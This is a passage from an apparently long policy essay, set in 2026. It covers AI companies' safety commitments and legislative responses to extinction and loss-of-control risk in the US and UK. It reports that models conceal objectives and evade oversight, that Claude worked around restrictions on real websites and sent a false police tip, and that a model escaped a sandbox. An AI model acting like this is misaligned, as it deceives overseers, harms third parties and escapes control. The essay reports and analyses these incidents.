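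Anthropic also says that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

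Before Anthropic filed for its IPO, the website The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of harms that securities law recognises, such as lawsuits and reputational damage. They mostly did so; for example, Anthropic warns that its models may improve too quickly for its safety measures, then lists the consequences for its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus addressed to the public.

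Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also explains who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz thinks they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

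These arrangements would let Anthropic put safety ahead of profit, which might be legally awkward for an ordinary company, but they don't require it to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) says investors should check whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

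### Money, computing power and staff

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much cleverer than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The pledge was less generous than it sounded because the amount would not increase as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged amount would be only 2 per cent of it.

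People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for computing power and never come close to providing even the promised share. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research.

Nobody outside the AI companies can reliably say what share of money, computing power or staff any of them now devotes to safety. Even the total budgets of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories are hard to see, because they belong to much larger companies. One of the few hard numbers comes from Amodei, who says Anthropic's filter against biological weapons accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. This is a continuing expense, but it addresses misuse, not loss of control.

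Safety research is also hard to classify, because much of it improves the product as well. Staff numbers are becoming less informative as models take over more of the research. A useful disclosure would separate work on controlling future systems from work on making current ones reliable, and state how much computing power each receives.

Anthropic could afford to spend more. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, though it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Those are large sums, but the fund is for public benefit in general, and neither promise slows the company down.

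Anthropic's computing contracts are among the clearest evidence that it means to keep scaling. Mills reports that some of them require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. Anthropic probably couldn't stay at the frontier without these contracts, but they make it very expensive to slow down, or to pause as it says it might one day need to, because it would lose revenue while still owing payments.

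### Models withheld and work suspended

AI companies have made some sacrifices. Anthropic did not put its Mythos model on general sale, because the model could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks, in some cases for under $50 a run. It presumably gave up revenue to prevent cyberattacks. The public got access to a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026. Meta also delayed its Muse agent by several months, a decision Zuckerberg cites as proof that companies can police themselves.

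Some other delays are weak evidence of what the companies believe. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never meant to sell that model, so it lost a research tool but no revenue.

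Anthropic suffered more from its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic was thus willing to lose business and antagonize the government over a principle, though one that had more to do with the abuse of power than with extinction. Both surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the dangers that Amodei describes.

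In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because of its own models' behaviour, though it called the impact of that behaviour minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In July, for example, one model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

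This makes testing harder, since a model that can't reach the internet can't show how it would behave there, but it does not stop Anthropic from training or selling models. The suspension came after the harm, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Still, the suspension is what one would hope for from a company that treats small failures as warnings of larger ones.

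### Outside evaluators and three dismissals

The September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access could matter more than any of these, because it would let them check the company's claims. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. They could observe safety practices day to day, whereas evaluators have usually tested a model briefly before its release.

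This would address a serious weakness. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of the companies' safety tests, and some developers paid the outsiders who tested their models. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the greatest danger comes from models that help build their successors, outside testers are most needed during that period.

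Anthropic and OpenAI both made the promise, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic still intends to keep its part. There is little public evidence yet of how either company has carried it out. Giving evaluators badges and desks would be a start, but a report that the evaluators published and the company disliked would be stronger evidence.

On 9 October, less than a month after making the promise, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this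 and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to the evaluator was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Either way, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may tell evaluators less, and even an evaluator with a company laptop relies on staff to point out what is worth looking at. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what its researchers may tell evaluators.

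### Models that their makers do not trust

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

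The report does not show how many employees hold each view, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But it fits what Anthropic told investors about models getting better at evading oversight, and Evan Hubinger's warning in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

If the companies do hold these models back, they will lose revenue, which would be the largest sacrifice so far. However, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Strangers couldn't use an internal model to make a weapon, but it could still escape or help build a more powerful successor. Withholding such a model from customers while using it for research would therefore address misuse but leave much of the danger that the companies' own staff describe as the worst.

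### Whether the race explains it

Companies that fear extinction and keep building usually say that it would not help for one company to stop on its own, and the experts Nolan cites agree. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown in June, but only if its global peers agreed and there was some way to enforce it. The Future of Life Institute adds that none of the companies offered to pause first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

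The argument is sound, but whether it applies depends on how a company's departure would change the risk, which no one has measured. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it stays in the race. It should stay if its departure would leave the lead to a more careless rival and raise the chance to 22 per cent, and leave if its departure would ease the competition and lower the chance to 18 per cent. A company that sincerely believes the risk is very high could therefore reasonably do either.

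In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Samin takes the second view of Anthropic. He thinks some people work on its models because they mistakenly believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. In his view, its participation makes everyone's death more likely and brings it closer. He gives no measurement either. But Anthropic has certainly added a strong competitor to the race, and Amodei's claim that others would build the same thing nearly as fast is hard to test while Anthropic is helping to set the pace.

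One company's conduct can also change what the others do. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". If so, restraint by one company might strengthen the others' promises, and a company acting alone has more influence than the race argument assumes.

The race between companies explains why none has stopped by itself and why promises to pause now depend on competitors. It could explain the computing contracts too. It does not explain why thresholds are vague, why executives can overrule their safety advisers, or why the companies don't publish what they spend on controlling future systems. Fixing these problems would slow the companies only slightly. Having outsiders test a model before staff use it widely would take longer, perhaps some weeks, but that is a short delay for a company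 that believes it may be risking everyone's life. Anthropic has taken more of these steps than the others, and xAI has taken very few.

Commercial pressure is also one reason companies press ahead, according to Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who was speaking for himself in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. That reading is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal, a month later, for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that sincerely wants a limit on everyone could still race until there is one, so its response to a rule that slowed every company equally would be better evidence of whether it only wants to win.

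## How the United States government has responded

The United States government has not made a rule that would slow every leading AI company equally, though such a rule would have to start there because most of those companies are American. Since 2023 it has required reports on the largest models, scrapped that requirement, and then asked companies for early access to their models. Federal officials have mostly treated AI as a possible source of cyberattacks and weapons, and have rarely talked about extinction except to dismiss it. The states have gone further and passed laws specifically for frontier AI. But California's law sets its threshold for a catastrophic incident far below extinction, at 51 people killed or seriously injured.

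### From licences to early access

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the publication of the statement on extinction that he signed, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and Altman replied about jobs.

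Congress never created the licensing agency that Sam Altman had proposed. Some senators did hear the case for extinction risk at length, at a closed forum on guarding against "doomsday scenarios" that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held in December 2023. The policy roadmap that he and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

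President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than anyone was then known to have used, and to report the results of their safety tests. It did not limit what they could build or sell. Much of the order concerned fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy. It did not mention extinction, though its definition of a dual-use model included the ability to evade human control. The Commerce Department then set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

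President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

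The administration disliked the phrase "AI safety" but kept more of the substance than Vance's speech suggested, treating several catastrophic risks as national security issues. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is mostly about building data centres and removing regulations. But it also states that developers poorly understand how frontier models work, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling them. It assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA.

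In June 2026, with models now able to find and exploit flaws in most major software, Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. The conditions for a licence are not public, and in early November officials were still declining to describe the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

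By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had intervened more directly against particular models than the Biden administration had. It did so because of what people might use the models to do, above all hacking. In September, the president had to say what he thought of a separate fear, that a model might itself act against everyone.

### September 2026 in Congress

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on a Tuesday, and by Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously" (Reuters, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*). Republican senator Josh Hawley formally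 demanded details of the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI.

The House leaders who control the calendar did much less. The House was in recess that week and had four more days of business before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one on AI. Many Democrats talked about AI as a task for 2027, when they might have a majority. One of them, Greg Landsman of Ohio, told Solender that fixing the national debt would take decades and enormous political courage. He called regulating AI "so straightforward" by comparison, because even the industry wanted it, but the Senate was already finding it difficult.

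Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that it would take work away from existing committees, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was undecided. Still, most of the people Solender spoke to thought the idea was popular.

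One supporter, the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, liked the idea of a select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn a great deal about AI. The lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

The lawmaker's anonymity is a reason to be careful about counting public statements. Congress has 535 voting members, so even 60 calls for action would come from only about 11 per cent of them. The number who are worried could be higher, since many members say nothing about most subjects, or lower, since in a week when the news was full of warnings members had more to gain by sounding concerned than by saying that Coxon was wrong. A confidential survey of legislators would be much better evidence than whether they spoke publicly.

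### "A hoax"

Asked on Thursday 10 September whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, Trump told reporters, "No, I don't have any", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He was concerned instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. On Sunday he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He also insisted that AI would do "more good than bad", according to Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*.

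On Monday 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump went further in posts on his Truth Social network. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) quotes several of them. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and compared it with his impeachment over Ukraine and the investigation into his campaign's ties to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

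In these posts, Trump questioned the motives of the people giving the warning and pointed to the disadvantage of slowing down if China did not. The second point is serious, and Amodei himself made it in January. None of the posts addresses the developers' argument. Trump did not claim that alignment is easy, or that a misaligned model would be weak.

In one post Trump also claimed that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. That claim makes sense only if some dangers from AI are real. He most likely believes in the danger of hacking, which his officials had acted on in June, but not in a takeover by machines. That position would be coherent, and close to treating catastrophe as real and extinction as fantasy. His position may also have softened, since in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said the two countries needed some "joint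 guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The Pentagon had dismissed the warnings before Trump called them a hoax. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that they amounted to a fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets. He thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Michael was not a neutral judge, because the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the source of the loudest warnings. He said the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

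Washington remained irritated with the companies after that week. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October people in Congress and the White House had come to see the current AI leaders as a serious political liability.

### Who was trying to persuade Congress

Campaigners had been warning the public for months before Coxon's post, which surprised many people. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in AI safety were trying to convince the public that superintelligence could end human civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, had decided that there was plenty of research on the subject but too few people explaining it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

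In July the campaign group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That is more than Congress initially gave the federal government's AI testing institute for a year.

On 16 September a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), describes the risks of the most advanced AI as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, instead of letting companies write their own rules, and to require independent audits. It also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the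 political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which do not usually campaign about extinction, also signed.

The breadth of that list is some evidence that the warning had spread beyond the people who first gave it, but weaker evidence that everyone on it believed the warning. A consumer group that wants compulsory audits because of today's products has no reason to refuse to sign a letter that also mentions existential risk, especially when the letter includes the qualifier "plausibly".

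Critics on the right and the left were suspicious of the alarm. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in the conservative Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested in the left-leaning American Prospect that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws.

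Existing law would cover part of the problem. Hacking into another company's computers is a crime, and regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers. But those laws mostly apply after the damage is done, and no federal statute required OpenAI to show that its agents were under control before it tested them on a system that turned out to be connected to the internet.

### What the federal bills would do

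In September, the bill with the best chance of passing had not been introduced. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would place a duty of care on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

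According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking steps to prevent such risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. How much power the government would have was still under discussion. This would matter a great deal, because a court might find it hard to uphold a ban on a model that had not yet hurt anyone. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Stan (2026) also describes this part of the plan in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

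The talks looked promising at first but stalled in less than three weeks. On 10 September the senators hoped to introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

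The other main proposals had texts or sponsors but no clear route to a vote. By early December 2026, none had become law.

| Proposal | How it would work | Danger it mainly addresses | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Duty of care; power to block a model; appeal to the courts; limits on state laws | Catastrophic risks, with weapons as the usual example | Talks stalled in late September |
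| Kill-switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must build in a switch with which a person can shut the system down | Loss of control | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan) | Independent audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size | Catastrophic risk in general | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders, Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; new federal department; prison terms | Loss of control and extinction | Unveiled on 23 September |

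The House audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closest to making the companies' existing promises mandatory. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's summary lists model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests), independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and one sponsor wants the bill to cover only the handful of companies with the most advanced models. Two of the sponsors circulated an earlier draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

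Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, directly address the risk of losing control of AI. A kill switch might stop a disobedient model running in one company's data centre, but only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model has not copied itself somewhere else. In the week of the warnings, Moran also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking.

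Only the bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, mentions the end of humanity in its definitions. According to the summary in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Development of the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the two men as progressives taking a stand against one type of AI.

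Several employees of AI companies supported the bill in their own names. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill would also be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide when a system exceeded human ability, given that AI already does so at some tasks and fails at others, and nobody knows how to test whether a system could disempower humanity.

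The Anthropic employees warned mainly about AI that its makers cannot control, but the senators with the most influence over a bill responded mostly with plans against misuse. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. In October she published a broader framework of six principles for "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

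Governments have a sensible reason to focus on misuse, which is the part of the warning they know how to handle. They have decades of experience with dangerous weapons and laboratories full of people who understand them. Testing whether AI models can help people build weapons would also bring in outside experts who might notice other problems. But a model could pass every such test and still deceive its developers.

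### The states went first

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" and to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or a model acting with little human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

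Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, a danger that tests before release would miss.

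New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

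In September 2026 California enacted another law, which set criteria and rules for the independent auditors who evaluate AI products. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported it, according to The Korea Daily. Such rules are important because an audit is worth little if the developer can choose a friendly auditor.

California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths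 or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but amendments later brought the law's definitions close to California's.

A threshold of 50 people is tiny next to the claim that AI could kill everyone. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and

8,200,000,000 ÷ 50 = 164,000,000,

so extinction would be some 164 million times as deadly as the smallest incident that California's law has in mind. Even the catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, in which AI kills a tenth of humanity, would be about 16 million times as deadly.

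Setting a threshold below extinction does not mean the legislators ignored the larger danger. A law that applied only to extinction would be useless because nobody would survive to enforce it, and a model that escaped its developer's control and killed 50 people would be a very good reason to worry about the next one. California's definition also includes evading control, so state law already covers the part of the warning that the leading senators mostly passed over.

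The penalties, though, seem designed for disasters smaller than extinction. Both California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, and far less for the leading laboratories. The laws also do not set a standard for how safe a model must be. A developer that weakened its framework, as most of the big developers have, could comply with California's law by publishing the weaker version and explaining the change.

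John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He is probably right about where to start, but someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent would want to know how soon the next step is coming.

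Regulation may not come from the states, because federal politicians keep trying to block state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a long moratorium on these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have replaced some of them with a federal rule. That rule might be stronger, since none of the state laws described here lets a state block a model's release. The coalition that wrote to the Senate feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

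### What the testing centre has to spend

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal body most directly concerned with whether frontier models are dangerous. In August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release, though it had no power to require this.

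For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed the agency to spend up to $10 million on the institute. NASA requested $304.2 million, about 30 times as much, for finding and deflecting asteroids in fiscal 2026. Even if Congress had increased the institute's funding tenfold since 2024, it would be only about a third of NASA's request.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because NASA has to build a space telescope, while CAISI can borrow the companies' models and, for weapons, the national laboratories' expertise. Intelligence agencies may also spend money on testing AI that isn't in public budgets. But CAISI has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies, which can pay them far more. If the federal government had the power to block unsafe models, it would need specialists who could identify them, and a budget of this size would not pay for many such specialists.

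### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. This removes the obstacle that stood out in September, a House leadership with no interest in scheduling a bill. Bills not passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so the sponsors of all four proposals would have to start again. Cantwell would normally be in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and Jeffries will have to decide about the select committee.

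It is not clear that voters in the 2026 midterms wanted a law to prevent extinction from AI. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they focused on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups in favour of safety did well, and considers strong legislation much more likely than before.

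Politicians notice which groups' campaign spending succeeds, so the second finding may matter more than the first. A member of Congress who privately thinks Coxon is wrong might still vote for audits if the groups opposing audits look weak.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. He has shown that he will restrain particular models that his officials consider dangerous, and that he dislikes both state AI laws and talk of the end of the world. A bill he might sign would therefore probably focus on cyberattacks and weapons, and override at least some state AI laws. Democrats would then have to decide whether to give up the country's only frontier AI laws in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models.

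## How other governments and international bodies have responded

Several foreign governments have put the danger of losing control of AI into official texts. The European Union has imposed enforceable duties to address it, Britain funds a public laboratory to study it, and Chinese officials have written about it since 2024. But they rarely mention extinction, and none has given up much to address the danger. Most frontier AI companies are American, which limits what other governments can do about them.

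### Britain's laboratory and its missing bill

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement on extinction in a speech. He said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people need not lose sleep over this and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration covers loss of control as well as misuse, and refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It doesn't mention extinction or require anything of its signatories.

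Britain's most expensive commitment is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and has more than 100 technical staff. The institute says it receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year, nearly nine times what Congress allowed the American institute to spend in fiscal 2024. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so it spends roughly 70 times as much relative to national income. The British institute's funding is still less than a third of what NASA requested for planetary defence. The institute has no legal right to access models, so it depends on companies to cooperate.

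Ministers founded Britain's AI Security Institute as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. They said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on control and mostly gave up questions that matter to critics of AI's present harms, so the change was less of a retreat from safety than it looked. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of one of the institute's sandboxes (test environments meant to keep a model away from other systems), according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

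By December 2025 more than 100 members of the UK Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had supported a statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI. They called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, citing the 2023 warning about extinction. The signatories were only about 7 per cent of the nearly 1,500 members of the two houses, and politicians risk little by signing. But they signed months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the subject became major news, so they were under less pressure to voice concern than American lawmakers were in September 2026.

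Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had introduced no bill by the end of 2025, and Britain has done less than California to impose binding rules. In September 2026 the foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that people would get AI's great benefits only if it was regulated, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

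### What the European Union can enforce

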